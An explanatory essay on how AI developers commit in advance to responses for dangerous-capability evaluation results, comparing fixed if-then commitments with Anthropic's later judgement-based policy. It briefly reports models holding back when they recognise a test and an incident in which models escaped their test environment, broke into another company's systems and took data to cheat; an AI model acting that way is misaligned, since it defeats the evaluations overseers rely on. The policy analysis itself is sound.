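# Committing in advance to a response for every result of an AI capability evaluation

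## What an evaluation result is and what it means to commit to a response

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and many also run them during training and after release. Several have published a safety framework, a document in which they promise what they will do if a test finds such an ability. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have one.

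Many of the promises are if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that if a model has capability X, the developer must have measures Y in place and must delay release or further development until it does. Each such promise sets one response to one result. Evaluations can also have other results, some of them messy, and people who work on AI policy disagree about how many of these a developer can usefully commit to a response for in advance.

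### From threat to decision

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which specifies who might do what harm and by what route. Karnofsky's example is a person with no deep knowledge of biology or chemistry who uses a model in place of an expert adviser. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno compares the harmful outcome to a gate and the person's money, skill and equipment to a ladder too short to reach it. A model can add some rungs, such as an explanation of uranium enrichment, but not others, such as centrifuges. The same model may therefore help a novice only a little and a well-equipped laboratory a good deal, so an evaluator has to decide which user to consider and what the model might supply that the user lacks.

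The evaluator then needs tasks. The ideal experiment would take determined people with some money and no deep expertise, give one group the model and the other only textbooks and a search engine, and count how many in each group managed to produce and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Participants can do laboratory work of similar difficulty on a safe stand-in for the pathogen. Evaluators can have a human expert play the model's role, see where novices need help, and turn the transcripts into questions for a quick automated test. The easiest substitute is to quiz the model on biology and chemistry, and simple tests of this sort were the usual practice when he wrote.

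Evaluators deliberately make the inexpensive tests easier than the real task. A model that fails one probably cannot do the real task, but a model that answers every question correctly may still give poor guidance to someone whose experiment has just failed.

A low score also means little unless the evaluators tried hard to get a high one. This effort is called elicitation, and it may involve better prompts, extra tools or further training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that seven of twelve frameworks stated an intention to draw out a model's full abilities. How much effort is enough depends on whom the developer is worried about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends matching the effort to the skill of the person in the threat model, and registering the match before testing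 begins. Registering it early matters for any commitment, because a developer that can change its elicitation after seeing early scores has some control over the result.

An evaluation produces a score, such as the share of questions a model got right or the difference in results between two groups of people. The developer compares it with a capability threshold, which describes a level of ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards or some other action. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the threshold describes what a model can do in the world, someone has to argue whether a given test score shows that the model has reached it. To allow for error, a developer can leave a buffer and act when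 the model comes near the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it.

Somebody then decides what to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares frameworks and shows that they differ on who that is. At the chip maker NVIDIA, the decision-maker depends on the model's risk score. A business-unit leader must approve a model at the fourth of five levels, and an independent committee must approve one at the fifth.

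### Kinds of result and kinds of response

A model that fails easy tests after serious elicitation is clearly well below the threshold, unless it recognised the test and held back, which researchers have seen in experiments. A model that does what the threshold describes is above it, but in biology a developer can seldom show this outright because nobody can run the experiment that would settle the matter. A model may also be near the threshold, and Google DeepMind's framework includes "alert thresholds" meant to give early warning of that.

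An inconclusive result differs from a near one because it reflects the limits of the tests, not how close the model is to having the capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The companies added these safeguards even though they had not found the capability.

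Tests can also give conflicting results. CSIS compares two from biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, researchers found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether people completed a series of laboratory steps. Both findings can be right, since writing a protocol and carrying it out are different tasks. But a developer with both results has to decide which of the two tasks its threshold refers to.

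A test may also reveal something nobody was looking for. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and taken information that helped them cheat on the test. Even a high score for hacking ability would not have shown this.

A developer can respond to any of these in roughly six ways, alone or in combination:

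- carry on as planned;
- test more, or test differently;
- add safeguards;
- restrict the release, for instance to vetted users, or withhold the model altogether;
- stop training more capable models;
- tell others, such as the board, a government or the public.

Some safeguards limit misuse of a model, by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by monitoring how people use it. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behavior, from theft. A company needs both, because anyone who obtains the weights may be able to undo the refusal training. Some commitments also cover models that the company has never released, because a thief could steal their weights from storage.

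Fewer of the frameworks cover the more expensive responses. By METR's count, all twelve describe safeguards on the deployed model and eleven cover protection of the weights, while nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

### Complete, specific, binding

A response plan lists what a developer will do for each possible result of an evaluation. Mathematically, it is a function from possible results to possible actions. *The current state of RSPs*, a reference post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes the core of a responsible scaling policy (an older name for a safety framework) as a plan for testing plus safety practices "as a function of risk assessment results".

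People who praise or criticise such plans often run three questions together:

- Is the plan complete? Every possible result, including the unforeseen, must have a response.
- Is it specific? An outsider who knew the result and watched the company should be able to tell whether it had done what it promised.
- Is it binding? The company must carry out the response when the result arrives, even at a cost, and must not swap the plan for a softer one because an unwelcome result is on its way.

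Here is a small invented plan for one capability, that of giving novices real help with a biological weapon.

| Result of the tests | Response |
|---|---|
| Clearly below the threshold | Release the model |
| Near the threshold | Test again every month and start building misuse filters |
| Above the threshold | Withhold the model until an outside team has tried for two weeks, and failed, to get weapons advice past the filters |
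| Inconclusive | Act as if above the threshold |
| Tests conflict | Act as if above the threshold, and run a laboratory trial |
| Anything else | Withhold the model and inform the board within three days |

The bottom row is a default response, which applies to any result the plan does not name. One such row is enough to make a plan complete, so completeness alone is easy to achieve. The plan is also fairly specific, although a real company would have to define "near".

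Without its bottom three rows, the table would be an ordinary if-then commitment with a warning stage, and the remaining rows would be as specific as before. But if a single model produced both of the biology results described above, better protocols and no effect in the laboratory, the company would have no entry for that combination and would have to improvise. If the rows were restored but every cell on the right contained "take appropriate measures", the plan would be complete again, but nobody could check it, because the company could release the model with a warning label or delete it and claim to have complied either way.

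Neither edit affects whether the plan is binding. A company could publish the table as it stands and still rewrite the row for "above the threshold" in the week the scores came in. Zhu traced 306 material changes that seven developers made to existing commitments across twelve revisions, and found that three-quarters of them weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Meta, for example, changed its response to a model at its "high" risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", a change listed in its own changelog. Language models did much of the study's coding of these changes, and no second person coded them independently, so the three-quarters figure may need correcting.

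A plan that its author can loosen at will gives outsiders much less to rely on than its wording suggests, even though changing a promise is different from breaking it and some revisions correct mistakes. Outsiders can rely on a plan more if someone other than its author can check that it is followed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the frameworks of five leading companies had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. Missing thresholds make a plan less specific, and without audits or a clear decision-maker, outsiders have more trouble holding the company to what it did specify.

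### Where the commitments came from

The idea originated with METR, which was still called ARC Evals in 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first to adopt it. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy's commitments covered only catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Level 3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomous abilities. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models.

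In the first response plan, Anthropic left level 4 undefined and promised to write that level's safeguards before any model reached level 3. It called the commitments its "current best guess" and expected to revise them quickly, though any change would need its board's approval.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week later, describes in general terms what such a policy should contain. METR wanted a developer to state which observations would make continuing unsafe, which protections it needed, how it would catch early warnings, whether it was prepared to pause, and how others could verify all this. Its biological-weapons example ties each response to a particular failure. A developer that cannot stop users from getting weapons help from a model does not deploy it, even inside the company. A developer that cannot secure the weights against theft protects them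 as well as it can and builds no further models with that ability until its security is good enough.

METR also proposed an escape clause that would let a developer set a commitment aside in stated circumstances. A company that judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, might in some cases keep developing AI. It would then have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

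The practice spread at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would set out when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and, in the extreme, would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that point. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also calls for "explicit processes" for models that meet or exceed a threshold. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. In the terms used above, the text calls for specific plans but lets the companies decide what the plans contain.

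Four more companies signed later. Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of a different kind.

### Four positions

Karnofsky argues in his primer for fixing specific responses in advance, so that a developer knows which safeguards it must have ready and by what point. Others think developers should keep their judgement and publish their reasons, as Anthropic did in a 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy that Karnofsky led. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on balance support this approach because they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow in practice. A third group accepts that nobody can list every result,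 and thinks a developer should commit to a default response, such as withholding the model, and to a fixed procedure for who decides what happens next and by when. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that companies under competitive pressure will drift towards the weakest threshold on offer. They propose a common minimum that outsiders can audit now and a public body could later enforce.

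## The case for fixing specific responses in advance

Advocates of fixing specific responses in advance think a developer should decide what a dangerous result requires before anyone has seen one. They argue that a company that has written down which safeguards a given capability requires will prepare better than one that has only promised to be careful, and will find it harder to talk itself out of acting. They do not think this makes AI safe by itself. Karnofsky (2023), for example, wrote in *We're Not Ready* that the world would pause AI development now if it were up to him, and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

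### How the commitment works

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer works through one commitment in full, for a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The developer starts by naming a tripwire, Karnofsky's term for a capability threshold that calls for costly safeguards. Here the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the footnotes, Karnofsky gives this person a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and says a substantial chance might be anything over 10 percent. Without figures like these, two people could agree on a model's test results and still disagree about whether it had crossed the tripwire.

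The developer then needs tests that give early warning. Quick tests can reassure a developer only while models fail them, so *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For the weapons adviser, the limit eval might have the model guide an amateur through all the laboratory work on a safe stand-in. Designers of quick tests can then pick one skill that the model would need for the limit eval, such as spotting what has gone wrong in a photograph of someone's experiment, and test that alone. A model without the skill would probably fail the limit eval too, so the developer can put off running it.

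A model that passed even the limit eval might still lack the tripwire capability, since helping someone in a controlled test differs from helping a terrorist. But nobody would have a practical way left to find out. Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably then assume that the capability may well be there, and act accordingly.

The required safeguards cover misuse and theft, as in METR's example. Karnofsky requires that a determined person reliably fail to get the dangerous advice from the model and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, but leaves the method open. To check the safeguards against misuse, a developer can hire a red team, a group that tries to get dangerous behavior out of the model, and accept the safeguards only if the team fails. Protection against theft is harder to check because one weakness can undo many good security practices. Karnofsky points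 to guidelines from the research institute RAND, which set out the security needed against different kinds of attacker.

A developer that cannot do both is not allowed even to store the model, which probably means pausing development once tests show the tripwire is near.

Karnofsky reserves tripwires for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, after allowing for how society would respond. Fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their detection after the first incidents. If a safeguard places little burden on a developer, the developer can adopt it as soon as the risk seems plausible, without a tripwire. His list of six candidates, which he calls a sketch, covers basic and advanced chemical and biological weapons, two kinds of cyber capability, political and commercial persuasion, and the automation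 of AI research itself. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

### Why decide before the result

By the time an evaluation result arrives, the developer has often paid for the training run, and the people reading the result may want to protect a launch. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies then have strong incentives to argue that the risk they found is acceptable. A company that picks its risk limit after seeing the estimate can always pick one just above it. Other industries set the limit first. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The paper adds that tying a limit to a decision makes people more likely to act on the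 estimate.

They are writing about limits on risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, and would use those limits to help set capability thresholds. But the argument also applies to capabilities, and it has the same weakness there. Once the limit is fixed, a company that wants to proceed has a reason to produce a low estimate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers who want to show that a model is bad at hacking may choose practice tasks that are less likely to bring the ability out. They can do this without being dishonest, because motivated reasoning also affects people who believe they are being fair.

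Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or asking separate assessors about separate stages of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent and releasing it. They support deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, but would use those limits to inform decisions, not to make them automatically, because they think risk estimates are still too unreliable to use alone.

A second argument is that safeguards take time to build. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company needs eighteen months to protect its weights and is a year away from a model that needs that protection. If it starts now, it will have to hold the model back for six months. If it waits for the test result, it will have to hold the model back for eighteen, and the pressure to break its promise will be much greater. A stated requirement lets the company work backwards from its forecasts and hire people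 in time. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, was less useful for such planning. It named dangerous capability levels and a range of safeguards but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards each level required, so a security team could not tell from it which ones to have ready.

The prospect of a delay is supposed to make companies take this planning seriously. When Anthropic announced its first policy, it argued that a required pause would push it to solve safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling" (quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*). In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, says that company leaders tend to see the teams that build new models as the lifeblood of the business, and security and safety as nice to have. An if-then commitment shows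 them that unfinished safety work could delay the next model.

Fixed responses also give outsiders a written plan to compare with a company's conduct. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind such policies, argues in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that when companies state their plans concretely and in public, other people can debate whether the plans are adequate and press for better ones, which is hard to do with a vague promise to improve safety later.

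How much outsiders can check depends on how a commitment is worded. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), assessors gave one company half marks on a safeguards criterion because the company promised that its models would "robustly" resist misuse but didn't define the word. Much of the value of such a standard, they wrote, comes from knowing in advance what counts as robust. Skilled outsiders also have to review the results. Painter worries that companies could publish detailed evaluations of every threat without any such reviewer checking whether the tests support the conclusions.

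The last argument is political. People who expect dangerous models soon can accept the same condition as people who expect them in decades or never. The first group expects it to bring in strong safeguards before long, and the second expects it to require little more than some testing. METR designed its proposal to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. Karnofsky adds that people can agree that certain conditions would justify a pause without agreeing that no others would. He thinks the most valuable step is to agree that preparing for a pause is necessary, because people can revise the conditions later.

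Karnofsky concedes in his primer that if-then commitments are unlikely to be cautious enough for some people who think the danger is huge and imminent, since no test can fully rule out a capability. At the other extreme, some people doubt that weighing costs and benefits ahead of time will ever be useful. If-then commitments appeal mainly to people in between, who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive but would trust a test to detect them.

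### A real response plan

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is an example of such a plan that a company had to follow. It was in effect from 14 May 2025 until February 2026, when, as Williams and Freund describe, Anthropic replaced it with the version that Karnofsky led. In 2023 an AI Safety Level had meant both a class of models and a set of safeguards, but by 2025 it meant only the safeguards. Level 2 was the baseline for all of Anthropic's models. Level 3 added stronger protection against misuse, and against theft of the weights by most attackers other than the most capable states.

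The policy had four capability thresholds. Two concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower of these if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The other two concerned AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

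A model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. That meant a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in how people draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic listed these findings and responses:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Not notably more capable than the last fully assessed model | No further testing |
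| Far enough below every threshold | Keep Level 2 safeguards, release the model and go on training |
| Just barely below a threshold | The Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training until Level 3 safeguards are in place |
| Able to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours | Aim to be at or near Level 3 security, publish an update and start testing for the full AI research thresholds |
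| Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below a threshold | Act as though it has crossed: move to Level 3 and check whether it needs Level 4 |
| Level 3 safeguards in place, and the model far enough below the next thresholds | Release the model and go on training |
| Level 3 safeguards required but not ready | Use interim measures, or restrict the model and further training |

The fifth row matters most because it required Anthropic to apply the stronger safeguards unless it could show that a model was safely below the threshold. Inconclusive or conflicting tests would therefore usually lead to the same response as a clear crossing. Anthropic foresaw that it might spend a long time unable to rule out a capability that its models were not demonstrably close to having, and this row led it to activate Level 3 safeguards the same month.

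The last row had several stages. If Level 3 safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to put in place. Anthropic might block some answers, hand questions on a dangerous subject to a less capable model, make its monitoring more sensitive, or move the model's weights to an isolated network. It would choose the measures that changed its customers' experience least, provided they were safe enough.

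If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the risk was theft, it would delete the weights. In the meantime, it would not train any model of equal or greater capability until it had met the Level 3 security standard and established that that standard was sufficient for the new model. It could resume training before finishing its protections against misuse, since a model that nobody outside the company can use or steal poses little risk of misuse. Anthropic expected it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete weights.

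These commitments are fairly specific about what happens in what order, but less specific about how to tell when a step is complete. Anthropic had to act "promptly" but set no deadline. Its red team had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help, but the policy did not specify how many hours the team should spend or what counted as a pass.

The tests had also become less specific. Christiano had praised the 2023 version for listing concrete evaluation results that would trigger Level 3. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced such preset tests with a requirement to argue, from the best evidence available at the time, that a model was far enough below the threshold. It said that preset tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons, but after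 the change the policy fixed the responses more firmly than the results that would trigger them.

The list also had gaps:

- Level 4 was still undefined. If the check in the fifth row showed that a model needed it, the only commitment was to specify the safeguards before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold.
- Hacking ability had no threshold and no required safeguards. Anthropic promised to keep assessing it, partly because the same skills might prove useful for defense.
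- Persuasion was missing altogether, because Anthropic thought the risk too poorly understood.
- For models that work against their operators, Anthropic promised a written argument that it had dealt with the risk, but only once a model reached the AI research thresholds.

No row covered a kind of result that nobody had anticipated. Where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, which was the closest the policy came to a default response. Under an escape clause in a footnote, Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

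### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

The best evidence that such a plan changes behavior concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model so that it answers requests its developer trained it to refuse. When Karnofsky wrote his primer in 2024, a person who knew the right patterns of dialogue could get leading models to cooperate with nearly any task. Anthropic's Level 3 standard required much stronger resistance to jailbreaks for requests that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, believes the company would not have reached the resistance it did without something very like that policy.

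Karnofsky attributes part of the improvement in robustness to research and a lot of it to coordination. Anthropic's researchers gave priority to constitutional classifiers, filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model, largely because the policy had created pressure for robustness. Engineers then had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap to run and continue updating them. Other staff had to help customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemption requests, and make sure that partners offering the models on other platforms used the same filters. These people had different managers and other priorities. The published goal let the Responsible Scaling Officer take part in decisions across the company that might weaken the protection. Karnofsky thinks that without such a goal, some teams would have made the work a priority, others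 would not, and robustness would have stayed low.

This is one insider's judgement, and he offers no comparison with a similar company that lacked such a policy. Anthropic might have built the filters anyway, since many of its staff care about misuse. Karnofsky has no obvious motive to flatter the old policy, because he gave this account in February 2026 while defending its replacement, but he did help invent policies of this kind. He is also unsure whether the extra robustness was worth the effort.

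His account supports the argument about preparation more than the argument about the threat of delay. He thinks the policy worked mostly because everyone at the company knew its leaders had publicly declared a goal, so anyone who put the goal at risk met resistance. A company could get that benefit by publishing a target without promising to pause. He reports a more mixed result on preventing theft of the weights. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff faster, but he worries that it also drew attention away from less glamorous work that would protect against a wider range of attacks.

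Painter has seen something similar at other companies, where writing a framework led to more staff and money for security and safeguards. He does not think those resources would have come otherwise. His team at METR advises companies on these frameworks, so he too has a stake in the work he describes.

### If the thresholds are guesses

Defenders of fixed responses largely accept the obvious objection that nobody knows where the thresholds should be. Karnofsky predicts in his primer that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two, and Christiano called the tests in Anthropic's first policy "extremely rough and preliminary".

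They answer that a rough trigger can still be useful if it errs on the early side. Christiano thought Anthropic's Level 3 threshold was well over 90 percent likely to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. If a threshold is too low, the company pays for safeguards sooner than it needs them, but if it is too high, a dangerous model may be in use or stolen before the safeguards exist. Money spent early may not be wasted either, because the same safeguards protect against several threats. Strong protection for the weights would help even against a danger nobody has thought of yet, as long as that danger depends on someone stealing the model.

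Early triggers do have drawbacks. Filters block some legitimate research, and METR warned from the start against evaluations that constantly raise false alarms. The case for an early trigger is therefore strongest where the possible harm is very large, which is one reason Karnofsky sets such a high threshold for damage. He also argues that companies should not wait for consensus on the risks before committing to safeguards, because they are building more capable models without waiting for it.

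Defenders also answer that developers can revise a bad guess, but this is harder to reconcile with the argument about bias. Anthropic's first policy treated an early form of autonomous replication, in which a model gets resources and copies itself without human help, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that trigger into a checkpoint that required only more testing and faster preparation. It explained that it had set the threshold while still working out what the threats were, and now believed that the abilities it had first described did not require Level 3 safeguards. Anthropic may well have revised a cautious guess as it learned more, as the defenders intend, but a company that simply found the old threshold inconvenient could have given the same explanation.

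Under version 2.2, Anthropic's board still had to approve any change, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also received the company's test reports. Anthropic also had to publish the new text before it took effect. In 2023, Christiano had considered board approval and publication much better than nothing, because they at least ensured a deliberate decision, but he also wanted effective independent oversight.

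## The case for keeping judgement and publishing reasons

Anthropic made its largest change to its policy on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced the plan under which a missing safeguard could halt training. The company now promises to assess the risk, decide what to do and publish its reasons. It no longer promises to hold a model back until its safeguards are adequate. People who favor this approach think that a developer cannot know years ahead which response to a dangerous capability will be right, and that a rule written too early may force a bad decision or tempt the company to misread its own tests.

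When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it said the old approach had partly worked. That approach had led the company to build stronger filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it often could not tell whether a model had reached one, so its case for action was weak, and governments moved slowly. The safeguards it expected to need next looked too hard for one company to build. It also argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

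Anthropic has since amended version 3 four times. Its policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current.

### How version 3 works

At the center of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a table of four capability thresholds. A model reaches one of them if it can:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons of known kinds;
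- stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new kinds;
- plausibly sabotage important work that people rely on it for, such as the training of later models;
- automate or dramatically speed up research, above all AI research.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from what it thinks every leading developer should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

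Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. At double the pace, two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, because computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, a year at double pace multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9).

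Anthropic recommends that a developer at that point be able to argue strongly that using the model or stealing its weights would not make anyone, even a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels, and controls that bind even the company's chief executive. Anthropic plans to fund research into unconventional security methods, keep central logs of its AI development and use AI systems to search them for problems, test Claude's behavior systematically, and improve its internal red-teaming. Even if it does all of this, it might still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

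These plans come largely from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals. Anthropic promises to maintain the list and report its progress, but describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. It may change the goals, though it says it will try not to lower one simply because it cannot reach it.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company describes its evidence and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and says whether it believes a model has crossed the threshold. It must explain why the benefits justify the risk, and admit when a model poses a significant risk even if rival models add to the same danger. The reports can also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use. The sabotage section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* contains eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have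 strong covert abilities. It also lists several ways the argument could fail and includes Claude's review of the argument.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models would pose anyway.

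Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it approves the choice of reviewer. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. They see an almost complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

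This procedure covers any result, even an unforeseen one, so it makes the plan complete in a limited sense. It specifies what Anthropic must publish and when, but for most results an outsider cannot use it to predict what Anthropic will do with the model.

### Which commitments are still firm

| Subject | Status in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Delaying a model until safeguards are adequate | Firm only in two scenarios that depend on competitors; otherwise Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |
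| Level 3 protections against help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Firm: Anthropic will maintain or improve them, though details may change |
| Protections at least as strong for new kinds of weapons | Firm once a model reaches that threshold |
| Regular Risk Reports | Firm |
| Outside review | Firm in the circumstances described above |
| New security methods, central logs, better red-teaming | Public goals that Anthropic may revise |
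| Security against the most capable states | A recommendation for the whole industry |

Anthropic also makes several firm promises about procedure. At least 200 employees must see each Risk Report unredacted, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. The board must still approve changes to the policy.

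Anthropic has therefore kept fixed responses where it already has the safeguards and knows how burdensome they are. It has loosened its responses to capabilities for which it does not yet have adequate safeguards, where a promise to delay would have been most burdensome.

### Commitments that turn out wrong

Karnofsky, who began pressing for the change in February 2025, argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing only if its author foresaw the future well, and otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. He also argues that people who have to follow a rule they find unreasonable may satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose, and may come to resent safety work in general.

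Karnofsky's example is the Level 3 security standard. Some employees thought it required Anthropic to stop even technical staff with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such insiders. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably met this less demanding interpretation even without one of the measures it worked on hardest, a limit on how fast data can leave its network. He still thinks the limit was a reasonable bet.

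The example involves an unclear commitment as much as a rigid one. Anthropic removed some of the confusion in May 2025 by stating that the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, which it could have done while keeping fixed responses.

The argument also depends on how hard it is to change a bad commitment. Anthropic always allowed itself to revise the policy, but Karnofsky describes this revision as long and laborious, taking about a year, and he would like the next one to be somewhat easier. People who fear that companies will find reasons to abandon their promises would see that difficulty as most of a commitment's value.

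Karnofsky is open to some commitments, but thinks a developer should worry more about making one when it is less sure that the commitment will prove right. By that standard, filters against known biological threats are a good candidate for a fixed response, because Anthropic has run them for more than a year. A pause is a poor candidate because nobody can predict the political conditions in which it would happen. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but has very little confidence that he could define them in advance.

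### Requirements nobody can meet

Karnofsky also argues that he and METR set the requirements by asking what safeguards would make the risk low, without asking whether a company could build them in time. The Level 3 safeguards turned out to be achievable. Level 4 was generally understood to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, and in February 2026 Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet it that quickly except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by slowing the company so much that the effect would be similar.

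He says this left staff to choose between gambling on ambitious projects that would probably fail and improving security little by little in the hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He says it also removed the urgency that had driven work on Level 3.

As evidence of the difficulty, Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that its fifth security level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. But the industry-wide recommendation for automated research is lower, at roughly RAND's fourth level, so the quotation doesn't show how long the recommended standard would take to meet.

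If the safeguards are impossible, a company could conclude that it should not build the model, as METR's original proposal implied. Karnofsky rejects that conclusion because he thinks rivals would carry on and gain from Anthropic's absence. His argument for going ahead without the safeguards therefore depends on that prediction as well as on the facts about security.

Anthropic could also have kept the old requirements until it was about to miss one and then used its escape clause. Karnofsky objects that staff would have had to work to two incompatible plans, one built around achievable goals and one around whatever would make the risk low. He also thinks other companies would have learned that such commitments last only until they become inconvenient. He thought an earlier, openly argued revision would set a better example, although he believed the point when Anthropic would be about to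 miss a requirement might be fairly close.

### Pressure on the risk assessment

Karnofsky's most distinctive argument is that a heavy penalty for crossing a threshold distorts the judgement of whether a model has crossed it. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds. This would have set the company back greatly and, he believed, done the public little good. He reports enormous pressure, which he felt himself, to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

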